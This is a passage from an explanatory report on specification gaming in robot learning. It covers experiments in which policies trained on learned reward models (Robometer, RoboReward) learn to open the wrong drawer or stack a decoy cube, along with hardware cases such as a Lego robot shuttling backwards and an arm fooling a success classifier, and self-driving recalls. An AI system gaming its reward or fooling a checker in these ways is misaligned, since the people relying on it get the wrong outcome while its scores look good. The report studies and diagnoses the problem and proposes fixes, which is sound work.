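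One test compared how well Robometer and two RoboReward models ranked failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same task. The score, Kendall's coefficient, is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for one no better than chance. Robometer scored 0.64 according to the paper's results table (the text gives 0.66), and the RoboReward models scored 0.50 and 0.47. If no two attempts tie, 0.64 means that 82% of pairs are in the right order.

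Liang and colleagues also found that RoboReward frequently gives top marks for an unrelated task, such as picking up the wrong object. They trained a physical arm with each reward model, starting from a policy that succeeded 20% of the time. Success reached 85% with Robometer but only 55% with RoboReward. They attribute the gap to these mistaken top marks, which ended attempts early and reinforced the wrong behaviour. This is evidence of a learned reward training a physical robot to do the wrong thing, though they don't count how often the trained arm took the wrong object.

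### Opening the wrong drawer

In the preprint *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found the same fault in Robometer and measured its effect on a policy. In their main task, a simulated robot arm was instructed to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt succeeded if the middle drawer ended at least 54 mm open. The researchers counted a wrong-object failure if the arm pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further and failed to open the middle one.

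The policy first learned by imitation, then practised for 5,040 attempts. After each attempt, Robometer received eight camera frames and returned a probability of success, which served as the reward. The researchers determined the true outcome from the simulated drawers' positions, which Robometer never received.

The control experiment used the same starting policy and training algorithm but rewarded true completion. The reward was the final opening of the middle drawer divided by 54 mm, capped at 1, so moving the upper drawer earned nothing.

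Before this practice, the policy succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Reward used in training | Training runs | Change in success | Change in wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| True completion | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward, larger model | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer with its published training recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |

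The 95% intervals extend about 3 to 5 points either way, so the small rise in wrong-object failures under true completion may be chance. The rise under Robometer is not chance, because it appeared in all five runs and in three more on a second machine. Only the reward differed between the groups, so the reward must be the cause.

The published recipe rewards progress at each step and ends an attempt once Robometer's success probability passes 0.6. In a separate set of drawer attempts, this threshold would have ended 89% of wrong-object failures but only 73% of successes. The recipe therefore repeats the same fault by also relying on Robometer to decide when the task is done.

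The extra wrong-drawer openings pass all three tests for specification gaming. Training optimised Robometer's score, opening the wrong drawer scored well, and the policy did not open the middle drawer, as it had been told to do. The wrong-drawer openings from before this training (14.1%) do not count, because the policy had then learned only by imitation, like the robots in Jiang and colleagues' experiments that kept picking up the usual object.

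### Why the usual checks missed it

An engineer would normally check that the reward model can tell successes from failures and that the policy's success rate rises during training, and in this case both were true.

The usual measure for the first check is the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Robometer achieved 0.850, where guessing would give 0.5. But when Luo and colleagues compared successes only with failures involving the wrong object, the figure fell to 0.539.

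The overall figure hides this because wrong-object failures were a minority. Of the 424 failures before training, 72 were wrong-object failures and 352 were other failures, mostly attempts that made little progress. Robometer separated successes from the other failures with a score of 0.914. The overall figure is the average of the two, weighted by the number of failures:

(72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914 = 0.850.

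A reward model can therefore do well on this check merely by recognising when an arm has achieved nothing.

The researchers tested what Robometer's score depended on by changing the instruction and scoring the same videos again. All scores fell to about 0.01 when the instruction was to pick up a cup. When the instruction was to open the top drawer, videos of the arm opening the middle drawer averaged 0.75, and videos of it opening the top drawer averaged 0.60. The score depended heavily on the requested action but hardly at all on which drawer the instruction named.

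Robometer's training included videos paired with the wrong instruction, which should have taught it to give such videos no credit. But two randomly chosen instructions usually differ by much more than a choice between similar objects. Luo and colleagues recommend adding training examples in which the robot performs the same action on another object in the same scene.

### Which behaviours grow

A wrong-object failure can become more common even if the reward model never prefers it to a success. Luo and colleagues explain this with a standard result about training that penalises a policy for moving far from its starting point. Let π₀(τ) be the probability that the starting policy produces a particular attempt τ, π(τ) the probability under the new policy, and r(τ) the reward. Training maximises

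E[r] − β × KL(π, π₀),

where E[r] is the average reward under the new policy. KL is the average of log(π/π₀) over the new policy's attempts and measures how far the policy has moved. The number β sets the size of the penalty. The best policy follows in three steps:

1. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one attempt to another cannot improve the total. So r(τ) − β log(π(τ)/π₀(τ)) must have the same value for every attempt.
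2. Solving for the new policy gives π(τ) = π₀(τ) × exp(r(τ)/β) / Z, where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each attempt keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. Luo and colleagues call this a tilt, and 1/β is its strength.
3. For a weak tilt, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β. An outcome with starting share p and average reward r̄ then has a new share of about p × (1 + (r̄ − m)/β), where m is the average reward over all attempts.

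So an outcome becomes more common when its average score is higher than the average of the attempts it competes with, which on the drawer task are all the attempts. Before training, Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 overall, so both outcomes should become more common.

The next table works this out for a tilt of 1/β = 2. This illustration is not from the preprint, and it assigns every attempt the average score for its outcome. The score of 0.18 for other failures follows from the other averages.

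| Outcome | Share before | Average score | exp(2 × score) | Calculated share | Share after real training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 3.60 | 30% | 27.4% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | 0.61 | 3.39 | 23% | 25.0% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.18 | 1.43 | 47% | 47.6% |

Each calculated share equals the share before, multiplied by the factor in the fourth column and divided by 2.08, the sum of the three products. A strength of 2 makes the changes about as large as those in the experiment, so the agreement in size is not evidence for the rule. The useful prediction is that other failures shrink and both remaining outcomes gain. Those two outcomes grow by nearly the same factor because their values, 0.64 and 0.61, are nearly equal.

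In a second drawer study with a different starting policy, the researchers compared individual test attempts from the same initial conditions before and after training. Across five runs, 302 attempts that had failed without involving the wrong object became successes, and 189 became wrong-object failures. Changes between success and wrong-object failure nearly cancelled out, with 45 in one direction and 50 in the other. The wrong-drawer openings came mostly from attempts that had previously achieved little.

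Luo and colleagues also made a more careful calculation, using each attempt's score and the reward gain that training achieved. For Robometer, it predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2. The measured increases across all eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2 points. For some other rewards, it predicted much larger changes than were measured. The calculation only reweights what the starting policy already did, whereas training can also create new behaviour, so it predicts the direction of a change more reliably than its size.

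If the rule is right, a better starting policy would be less vulnerable. Suppose Robometer's average score for each outcome stayed the same, but the policy began with 90% successes, 5% wrong-object failures and 5% other failures. The overall average would be about 0.62, slightly above the 0.61 for opening the wrong drawer, so wrong-object failures would not become more common. The tested policy failed more than four times in five, so training had many low-scoring attempts to replace.

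Strong optimisation can do more damage. In another set of experiments, the researchers left the drawer policy unchanged and trained only a selector, which chose among 24 fixed patterns of random noise from which the policy generates its motion. In one run, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 of 64 attempts and successes fell from 12 to 4, while Robometer's average score rose from 0.30 to 0.79. Under strong optimisation, the outcome that gets the very highest scores matters most, and on this task that was often opening the wrong drawer.

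### Predicting the result on a stacking task

An explanation fitted to one result is only weakly supported, so Luo and colleagues made predictions for a second task before training. The arm had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block while a decoy cube stood nearby. The starting policy chose a cube mainly by its position, so when it stacked the decoy, it did so instead of stacking the correct cube. The relevant comparison was therefore between those two outcomes.

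Robometer gave higher scores when the arm stacked a cube taken from one of the two positions, whichever cube it was. The researchers predicted that the arm would stack the wrong cube more often after training on Robometer if a decoy of nearly the same red as the target stood in the favoured position. Wrong-cube stacks rose from 20% to 69% after that training, while training on true success eliminated them. The researchers predicted no increase with the cubes swapped, and training on Robometer then cut wrong-cube stacks from 18% to 0%.

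They also correctly predicted no increase when the policy trained on a mixture of near-red and blue decoys. The blue decoy was easier for Robometer to tell from the target, and the policy had to use the same position-based rule for both colours.

These are good tests because the predictions could have failed. The predictions also depend heavily on choosing the right comparison. With the cubes swapped, decoy stacks averaged about 0.52 and all attempts averaged 0.34. If the researchers had compared decoy stacks with all attempts, as they did in the drawer task, they would have wrongly predicted an increase. To choose the right comparison, someone has to study how the starting policy behaves before applying the rule.

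### The same policies on a physical arm

Luo and colleagues next ran the drawer policies on a physical robot arm, a Franka Research 3, with a cabinet that matched the simulated one in size and layout. They had trained the policies entirely in simulation. Each condition had 120 trials.

The starting policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials. The policies trained on Robometer did so in 24.2%, and those trained on true completion in 10.0%. The success rate rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with true completion. Again, the success rate alone would have shown an improvement in both.

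The two wrong-object rates differ by 14.2 percentage points, but the size of the difference is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25. The direction is more certain, because each of the three Robometer runs had 9 to 11 wrong-object failures in 40 trials, while each of the three completion runs had 3 to 5. The researchers had also chosen this comparison before the first trial and mixed the conditions in random order.

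The experiment shows that behaviour learned by gaming a reward in simulation can carry over to a physical robot. Pulling the wrong drawer is an ordinary movement that does not depend on an error in the simulated physics. The experiment does not show whether the physical robot would have learned the behaviour from its own trials.

Indirect evidence suggests that training on a physical arm could also reinforce wrong behaviour. When the researchers gave Robometer videos of the starting policy on the physical arm, its scores averaged 0.59 for wrong-object failures, 0.34 for successes and 0.10 across all trials. Because wrong-object failures scored above the overall average, training on those videos should make them more common. Liang and colleagues also report that RoboReward reinforced wrong behaviour on a physical arm.

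The study is small. It covers two simulated tasks, with one to eight training runs per reward, and only the drawer task was tested on a physical robot. An upper drawer that is already partly open may also make the mistake unusually easy.

### A check before training and a repair

An engineer can apply the rule before training because it depends only on the starting policy's behaviour. The engineer runs that policy, labels each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and scores each one with the reward model. If wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they are compared with, training will probably make these failures more common.

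In Luo and colleagues' studies, this check took between 120 and 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. Its predictions were correct in all nine studies in which they trained the full policy, and they made seven of those predictions before training. On a physical robot, a person could label the attempts by watching videos. The check will miss any failure that nobody thought to label separately.

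Several simple repairs failed. Stopping training earlier led to fewer wrong-object failures but also a smaller gain in successes. Subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for "open the middle drawer" made matters worse, because the resulting score usually ranked wrong-object failures above successes. Removing the reward whenever any other object moved by more than 1 mm penalised nearly all correct behaviour, since the starting policy had nudged another drawer in 85 of its 88 successes. Training with that rule cut successes from 88 to 25 of 512.

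The repair that worked was to redraw the camera frames before Robometer scores them. After each simulated attempt, the program goes back to the eight moments when the camera recorded a frame. At each one, it returns every object that the instruction does not name to its starting position, leaves the robot and the named object where they were, and redraws the frame. If the arm opened the upper drawer by mistake, the new frames show that drawer in its starting position, so the attempt gets a low score. The average score of wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27.

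Training on this re-rendered reward raised success on the drawer task by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, nearly the same changes as training on true completion produced. In the stacking arrangement where wrong-object stacks had reached 69%, it cut them to zero and raised success from 19% to 82%. The wrong-object stacks returned when the program redrew the frames without moving anything back. On the Franka arm, policies trained with the repaired reward opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of 120 trials, though the researchers ran these trials after the other conditions rather than interleaving them.

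The repair doesn't require labels or retraining the reward model, but it does require a simulator that can restore an earlier moment and move selected objects. An engineer training directly on a physical robot can't do this and has only the recorded pictures. The repair also erases what happened to the other objects, so a robot that knocked over a glass while opening the right drawer would get the same reward as one that left the glass standing.

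## Which cases happened on physical robots in the laboratory?

In Luo and colleagues' hardware trials, the Franka arm opened the wrong drawer, which it had learned to do in simulation. In a few other cases, a robot learned the unwanted behaviour on the hardware itself. Most of these involve small, cheap machines: a Lego teaching robot, a vacuum cleaner and a model car.

### A line follower that drove backwards

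Vamplew (2004), in *Lego Mindstorms Robots as a Platform for Teaching Reinforcement Learning*, ran the learning algorithm Sarsa on board a robot built from Lego Mindstorms, a construction kit with motors, sensors and a small programmable computer. In one task the robot had to follow a marked path. It could move forward, turn left or turn right, and it received reward for staying on the path. The obvious way to earn this reward was to drive forward and turn wherever the path turned.

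According to *Specification Gaming Examples*, the robot instead learned to drive forward along the straight section at the start of the path, reverse slowly by alternating left and right turns, and drive forward again.

No action was meant to move the robot backwards, but two turns together can do so, depending on how the wheels make a turn. If one wheel runs forward and the other runs backward at the same speed, the robot spins on the spot, and a left turn followed by a right turn changes nothing. But suppose the robot turns by reversing one wheel while the other stands still:

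1. The left wheel rolls back. The robot swings left around its right wheel, and its centre moves back.
2. The right wheel rolls back. The robot swings right around its left wheel, and its centre moves back again.
3. The robot now faces in its original direction, but it is further back along the track.

If the wheels are a distance w apart and the robot turns through an angle θ each time, a pair of turns moves it back by 2w sin(θ/2). With wheels 10 cm apart and 20-degree turns, that is about 3.5 cm.

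Suppose the reward is 1 point for each step on the track. A robot that shuttles along the first straight then earns as much as one that follows the whole path perfectly, so any risk of losing the line at a bend makes shuttling the better choice.

Sarsa may have increased this preference. The algorithm keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the future reward that follows from taking action a in situation s. After each step it moves the estimate towards

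r + γQ(s′, a′),

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, and a′ is the action the robot takes next. During training a′ is sometimes a random trial action, so the estimates include the cost of the robot's own experiments. A random turn does little harm on a straight but may lose the line on a bend.

The remedy was to add a reward for the forward action itself. The most direct remedy would have been to reward the robot's position along the path, so that moving back cancelled the gain from moving forward, but the robot's few sensors could not measure this position.

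Suppose the bonus is 1 point for each forward action, and shuttling takes 10 steps forward and 30 turns to get back. Over those 40 steps, the robot earns 40 points for staying on the track and 10 for moving forward, or 1.25 per step. Following a path that needs one turn in every four actions earns 1.75 per step. The bonus works partly because the robot is slow to zigzag back. If it could get back in 10 turns, shuttling would earn 1.5 per step, and a modest risk of losing the line at the bends could make shuttling the better choice again.

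This case passes all three tests for specification gaming, and the evidence for it is good. Vamplew ran the experiment and is credited in the list with supplying the entry. It is still one researcher's account of one robot, but anyone watching could see that the robot never got past the first straight.

### Two robots that had to avoid collisions

The evidence for the vacuum cleaner is much weaker. A Twitter user going by Custard Smingleigh described connecting a neural network to a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner with bumper sensors. The reward encouraged speed and discouraged hitting the bumpers. According to the post, "It learnt to drive backwards, because there are no bumpers on the back."

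The explanation is plausible. The owner wanted the robot not to bump into things, but the reward only counted bumps that the sensors could detect, so reversing into a table leg carried no penalty. The speed reward must also have treated backward motion as positive, since otherwise reversing would have lost points. That mistake is easy to make, and a similar one gave the simulated Jetbots in the Isaac Sim tutorial positive reward for reversing.

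However, the post is the only source. *Specification Gaming Examples* took the story from a Tumblr blog that repeated the post, and it gives no measurements and links to no video of the robot. The post is evidence that someone reported this behaviour and gave a sensible reason for it, but it can't establish how consistently the robot reversed, or even that the experiment took place. It also isn't evidence of a fault in the product as sold, because the owner had added the neural network.

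A hobbyist's robot car is a better-documented case. *Problem and Setup*, a project log on Hackaday.io, describes training the car to drive around an apartment for as long as possible without hitting anything. The car had a single camera and drove at about 40 cm per second, and the policy chose the steering angle ten times a second. An accelerometer detected collisions. After each one, a fixed routine backed the car up and turned it round, so training could continue largely unattended.

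The reward was a penalty for each collision and zero at all other times. The first behaviour the car learned was to drive in tight circles.

The highest possible score with this reward is zero, and a car can keep that score indefinitely by circling on a clear patch of floor. Touring the apartment without a collision also scores zero but is much harder to learn. The builder called the circling "correct given the problem statement" but not the behaviour they were looking for. It counts as specification gaming because the builder wanted the car to travel around.

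The builder then added a small penalty that grew with each step the car spent turning. This let the car make the short turns it needed while penalizing circling heavily. Suppose the penalty is c on the first step of a turn, 2c on the second, and so on, and returns to zero when the car straightens out. A one-second turn to avoid a chair lasts 10 steps and adds up to a penalty of 55c. Circling for ten seconds lasts 100 steps and adds up to 5,050c, about 92 times as much for a turn only ten times as long.

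After the change, the car learned to get around some of the obstacles in the apartment and generally drove straight for longer. It still failed to avoid unfamiliar obstacles, and changes in daylight affected its driving. These were competence failures, since each collision reduced the car's reward.

In the log, the builder explains both the reward and the repair first-hand, which makes it much better evidence than the Roomba post. It contains no counts, though, and no record of how long the repair took. The builder could not measure progress consistently, because the length of each drive depended heavily on where in the apartment the car started. Training on the physical car took so long that they concluded such experiments need a simulator.

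### An arm that reached the right place without draping the cloth

The clearest case on a research arm was part of a planned comparison. In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) trained a Sawyer, a physical arm with seven joints, to drape a cloth over a box. In one version, the reward depended only on the distance between the gripper and a goal position. The arm moved its gripper in a straight line to the goal and failed to drape the cloth.

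A reward based on distance at every step favours the quickest approach, which is a straight line. But no straight-line motion can drape the cloth in this task, so the arm had to take a longer route to succeed and would have received less reward along the way.

This case meets all three tests, and the evidence is strong because the paper shows pictures of this run next to a successful one. However, the researchers expected the failure and included this version to show why a robot needs to see the cloth. The policy also received no camera images, so the reward was not its only disadvantage.

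### A classifier that reported success

Singh and colleagues mainly aimed to replace such hand-written rewards with a success classifier, a reward model that predicts only whether the task was done. They warn that a policy can learn to reach situations unlike any in the classifier's training data, which the classifier may wrongly label as successes.

*Specification Gaming Examples* quotes Singh's 2019 article about this work, which describes a robot arm that was supposed to push a green object onto a red marker. The arm did not do the task, but the classifier gave a success probability of 1.0. The arm had moved in a peculiar way that did not appear in the failures used to train the classifier.

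It is unclear whether the arm was physical. The run does not appear in the paper, whose pushing tasks use a mug and a coaster both in simulation and on hardware. The animation's file name includes "pr2", which suggests the PR2, a research robot that researchers also simulate. The case is good evidence that a policy can fool a classifier, but it should not count as a hardware case.

The paper includes hardware tests of the same kind of reward. The reward was log p, where p is the classifier's probability of success, so it is 0 when p is 1 and falls to −4.6 when p is 0.01. The Sawyer arm learned three tasks from camera images, and each success rate below comes from 10 trials.

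| Task | Classifier fixed before training | Human labels added | Robot's own images added as failures | Both | Human labels | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% | 25 | 90 minutes |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50 | 4 hours |
| Put a book in an empty slot | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% | 75 | 3 hours |

The zeros in the second column could mean that the arm fooled the classifier, but an arm that never learned to earn a high score would also have failed every trial. Both repairs worked, which is indirect evidence of gaming because they were designed to correct a classifier that mistakes failures for successes.

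The method that uses human labels works as follows:

1. The researchers train the classifier on an initial set of example images.
2. The arm practises, with log p as its reward.
3. Every 250 or 500 steps, the program finds the image since the last question that has the highest success probability. It asks a person whether that image shows a success.
4. The program adds the answer to the training data and adjusts the classifier, and the arm continues practising.

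A common approach is to ask the person about the images that the classifier is least certain about, but Singh and colleagues found that this did not work very well. It would never select a failure with a probability of 1.0, like the one with the green object, because the classifier is completely certain about it. Choosing the images with the highest probability would select that failure first. If the person's answer brings the probability down to 0.01, the reward for that behaviour falls from 0 to −4.6, and training no longer favours it.

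The other repair needs no person during training, because it labels every image from the robot's own practice as a failure. Some of these labels will be wrong once the arm improves and begins to succeed. But real successes also appear among the examples that the researchers provided, while real failures appear only among the images labelled as failures, so the classifier can still give successes a higher score. This method normally needs many examples of success, but the researchers provided only 80 for each task.

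When the person answers "yes", the combined method adds the image to the examples of success. A "no" adds nothing, because the program already treats that image as a failure. The automatic failure labels stop the arm from exploiting the classifier's mistakes, and the person's answers give the classifier more varied examples of success.

This repair required little labelling. In the book task, the person labelled 75 images out of about 19,000 steps, or roughly 0.4%. But it depends on the person recognising a failure from an image, and they would probably have labelled the simulated hand that hovered in front of its object a success.

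Liang and colleagues trained a physical arm with RoboReward. The arm's policy may also have exploited a learned reward, but they did not count how often the arm did the wrong thing.

### Circuits that used unplanned physical effects

Two experiments with electronic circuits show that optimisation on real hardware can also use unplanned physical effects. Neither experiment involved a robot, and the accounts here come from short entries in *Specification Gaming Examples*.

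In the first case, which Thompson published in 1997, an evolutionary algorithm designed a circuit that needed a particular logic gate to work, even though the gate was not connected to the rest of the circuit. The circuit relied on peculiarities of the physical hardware that circuit diagrams leave out.

In the second, published by Bird and Layzell in 2002, the algorithm was supposed to produce an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. Instead, it produced a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers.

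Only the radio is clearly specification gaming. It picked up a signal from the computers instead of generating one, and would presumably have stopped working if someone had switched them off. Thompson's circuit performed its task, so it would count as gaming only if the designer had also wanted a circuit that did not depend on the quirks of one piece of hardware.

These circuits were physical and the radio signals were real, so no simulator error was involved. The mistake was to assume that the circuit's output could only come from the circuit itself. Vamplew's robot also moved backwards because of a real physical effect, which was not apparent from the names of its three actions.

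## Is there any recorded case in a robot doing real work?

The leading candidates among working robots are all self-driving cars, and on the public evidence none passes all three tests for specification gaming. The closest is a series of incidents in 2025 in which driverless taxis run by Waymo slowed or stopped for school buses, then drove on while the buses' red lights were still flashing.

Self-driving cars have unusually detailed public records. A US carmaker that finds a safety defect must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which publishes the report. Factory arms, warehouse robots and vacuum cleaners fall outside this system, so specification gaming by one of them would not appear there.

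### What the records capture

A recall report has fields for the defect, the safety risk, the cause, the components involved, the sequence of events and the remedy, but none for what a system was trained to maximise. A report may not even give the cause. Waymo left that field blank in its report on school buses, and in Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086*, about a car that dragged a pedestrian, the entry is "NR", for "not reported".

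NHTSA can also investigate before any recall. The public summary of a new investigation gives a short description of the problem and the number of incidents, crashes, injuries and deaths. For example, NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) concerns a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed near schools. It lists four incidents, three of them from social media, and no crashes. The summary would not show whether the cars had learned to speed, or from what.

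The regulator asks makers for much more detail in its written questions. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA sent Waymo 12 requests about school buses. They covered the causes, the failure mechanisms, every relevant design change since March 2020, and the decision-making behind each potential violation. On the same day, in *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), NHTSA sent Tesla 11 requests about cars that ran red lights or used the wrong lane while its Full Self-Driving software was on. NHTSA did not ask in any of these 23 requests what reward or other objective any part of the software was trained on. A maker might include one in a full answer about causes, but could also answer by describing only the faulty decision.

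### A rule that Tesla wrote

A robot following a badly chosen rule in an engineered controller can look to a bystander just like one gaming its specification, so the official account of how a behaviour arose matters more in identifying specification gaming than the behaviour itself.

Tesla's 2022 recall shows why. It covered 53,822 cars that could roll through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph. This looks like a textbook case of gaming, in which a car rewarded for quick journeys learns to cut its stops short. It could equally be a habit copied from human drivers. But Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) describes a function called "rolling stop", which Tesla had released in October 2020 and which worked only under seven conditions:

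- the function was enabled in the car's settings
- the car was approaching an all-way stop
- it was travelling below 5.6 mph
- it detected no relevant moving cars near the intersection
- it detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there
- it had sufficient visibility
- every road entering the intersection had a speed limit of 30 mph or less

If any condition failed, the car was supposed to stop completely. Tesla's engineers may have had human drivers in mind, but the function followed a list of conditions and did not learn by imitating drivers. The cars also did what their designers intended, since the function's purpose was to let them roll through without stopping. Tesla fixed the fault by switching the function off.

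A year later Tesla recalled 362,758 cars with the same driving system. Fortune (2023) reported that the examples in the notice included "not coming to a complete stop". With the written function disabled, the cause is less obvious. A car could roll through a stop because of a different rule, a network trained on human driving, a missed sign or a reward for saving time. The second recall is therefore a weak candidate for gaming, although the first recall does not rule gaming out.

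### A collision that Cruise's software misread

In October 2023, a driverless car from Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, dragged a pedestrian while pulling over. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) sets out the sequence:

1. A car with a human driver hit the pedestrian and threw them into the Cruise car's path.
2. The Cruise car moved to the right and braked hard, but still hit the pedestrian.
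3. The software that detects collisions wrongly classed this one as an impact from the side.
4. The car came to an initial stop and then tried to pull over out of traffic, pulling the person forward.

Cruise had designed the cars to pull over after some collisions and stay still after others, depending on where the impact was, how severe it seemed and who else was involved. In this case the car should have stayed still, but the software selected the pull-over response, which was designed for a different kind of collision.

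The report does not say whether the collision detector was a trained network. Even if it was, an accurate detector would have scored better in training than one that made this mistake. On Cruise's account, this was a competence failure, because the software failed to recognise what had happened. The outcome was much worse than in any of the laboratory cases, but severity does not determine whether a robot has gamed an objective.

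### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo designed its cars to keep out of the way of what it calls priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a car yielding to a stopped school bus could calculate that it was blocking that bus or another priority vehicle. It then moved out of the way while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

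The cars already had the features for keeping clear, but they began to behave this way only with a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. The new version sometimes classified a car as being in the way when the car should have stayed put.

A simple calculation shows how a new predictor can expose an old fault. Suppose the software assigns a cost B to blocking a priority vehicle and a cost S to passing a stopped school bus, and q is its estimate of the probability that the car is blocking something. If the car takes the cheaper option, it moves when

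q × B > S.

If B is 10 and S is 4, then with q at 0.1 waiting has an expected penalty of 1, which is less than S, so the car stays. If a new predictor raises q to 0.6 in the same scene, the expected penalty rises to 6 and the car drives on, even though B and S haven't changed. With S above 10, the car would stay still for any value of q.

These numbers are invented, and Waymo does not say in its report whether its software compares costs or follows a fixed order of rules. But Waymo changed the software so that it no longer ranks getting out of the way above staying still for a school bus, which has the same effect as raising S.

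This comes close to specification gaming, because the car served one stated aim at the expense of a more important one, but there is no evidence that training produced the behaviour. Waymo describes designed features that had the wrong priority and were triggered by bad predictions. The predictor was probably a trained network, but training normally rewards a predictor for accurate forecasts, so a wrong prediction about blocking a bus would have scored badly. The case would count as specification gaming if a document showed that Waymo had trained a driving policy with a penalty for blocking buses, and that the policy had learned to avoid the penalty by driving past them.

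Waymo finished installing the remedy on 17 November 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the remedy was installed, according to a Reuters story in Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), and their causes have not yet been determined.

In one of the later incidents, a remote worker made a mistake. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and sent a question to the worker, who was in Michigan: "Is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) cites preliminary findings by the National Transportation Safety Board for this account. Five other vehicles passed the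 same bus. To a bystander, this incident would have looked the same as the earlier ones, in which the car's own software was at fault.

| Case | Official account of how the behaviour arose | Did training optimise a score? | Did the behaviour score well? | Did it miss the intended outcome? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla's rolling stops, 2022 recall | A written function with seven conditions | No | No score | No | Badly chosen rule |
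| Cruise's pullover, 2023 | A designed response to a misread collision | No evidence | No evidence | Yes | Competence failure |
| Waymo's school buses, before the fix | Designed features with the wrong priority, set off by bad predictions | Not stated | Not stated | Yes | Probably a badly chosen rule |
| Waymo's school buses, after the fix | Under investigation; a remote worker's error in one incident | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | Open |

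### Newer candidates

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes how its cars, on faster roads, may slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that might be impassable. A written speed rule, a poor estimate of the water's depth or a learned reluctance to stop in fast traffic could each explain this behavior.

In November 2026 Waymo announced two more recalls, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. One concerns cars that entered closed freeway lanes and kept driving. This behavior has no settled explanation, and Waymo was still working on a remedy. The other recall followed a collision in which a car was obeying a police officer's directions until something temporarily obstructed the officer. That sounds like a problem of perception or memory.

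The inquiry into Tesla's red-light and lane violations covers far more vehicles, about 2.88 million according to NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025). The violations are of several kinds and no written function obviously accounts for them, so it is reasonable to look for learned misbehaviour here. But a policy that copied careless drivers would commit the same violations as one rewarded for fast progress, and only the second could be gaming. None of these newer candidates is stronger than the school bus case, for which Waymo at least published a mechanism.

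### How a case could go unseen

A case could happen without reaching a public record. Engineers might simply find it in simulation or on a test drive and fix it before release. Lehman and colleagues found that researchers seldom publish such faults, and companies have even less reason to. A recall also requires a safety risk. If a delivery robot learned to circle an empty car park, like the hobbyist's car in the apartment, its owner would lose time and money but would have no safety defect to report.

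Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* describes an investigation in which the news site TechCrunch used US workplace-safety data to show that Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, caused dozens of injuries to test drivers in one year. TechCrunch called the data somewhat incomplete, largely because the reporting rules are narrow. The most common cause of injury was sudden braking, often for debris that was not there.

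Braking of this sort is easy to misclassify. A policy that loses a great deal of reward for a collision and almost nothing for an uncomfortable stop could learn to brake hard whenever a detection is uncertain. That would be gaming if the designer wanted a smooth ride. A car with a faulty detector would brake just as hard and sprain the driver's neck in the same way, so an injury record alone could not distinguish the two causes. Phantom debris suggests a faulty detector.

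Even on public roads, an isolated incident may be known only to the manufacturer. Waymo's first known school-bus incident of this kind was on 22 September 2025, when a car slowed to 5 mph and drove past the bus. Waymo found it through its own monitoring, and no police officer or school district issued a citation. NHTSA began its investigation on 17 October because of media reports about another incident, in which a car came out of a side street and turned left around a bus while children were getting off (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

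The number of recorded incidents also varies by source. In its recall report, Waymo listed 12 related citations up to mid-November 2025. The Austin school district documented 19 violations and schools in Atlanta documented another six, according to Reuters. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports at least two dozen in Austin by January 2026. These figures show that no single record is complete, but they cover different periods and kinds of event, so they do not show that anyone concealed an incident.

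In October 2025 NHTSA began an audit of Tesla after finding numerous crash reports that the company had filed several months or more after the crash, according to the agency's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025). A late report still becomes part of the record, but until it is filed, an outsider will count too few crashes.

Confidentiality is a bigger obstacle to finding out why something happened. Makers can ask NHTSA to withhold business information, as Tesla did in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), which accompanied its answers in another investigation. The public copy of Waymo's reply to questions about school zones shows the questions in full, but the answers are blank, presumably because they were redacted. Even the total number of school-bus incidents in the latest Waymo inquiry is confidential, according to *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted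 Came After the* (2026), an article on Bot Mutiny, a small news site whose writers read NHTSA's filing. A company that had to describe its reward function would very likely claim the same protection.

### How many cases could the records miss?

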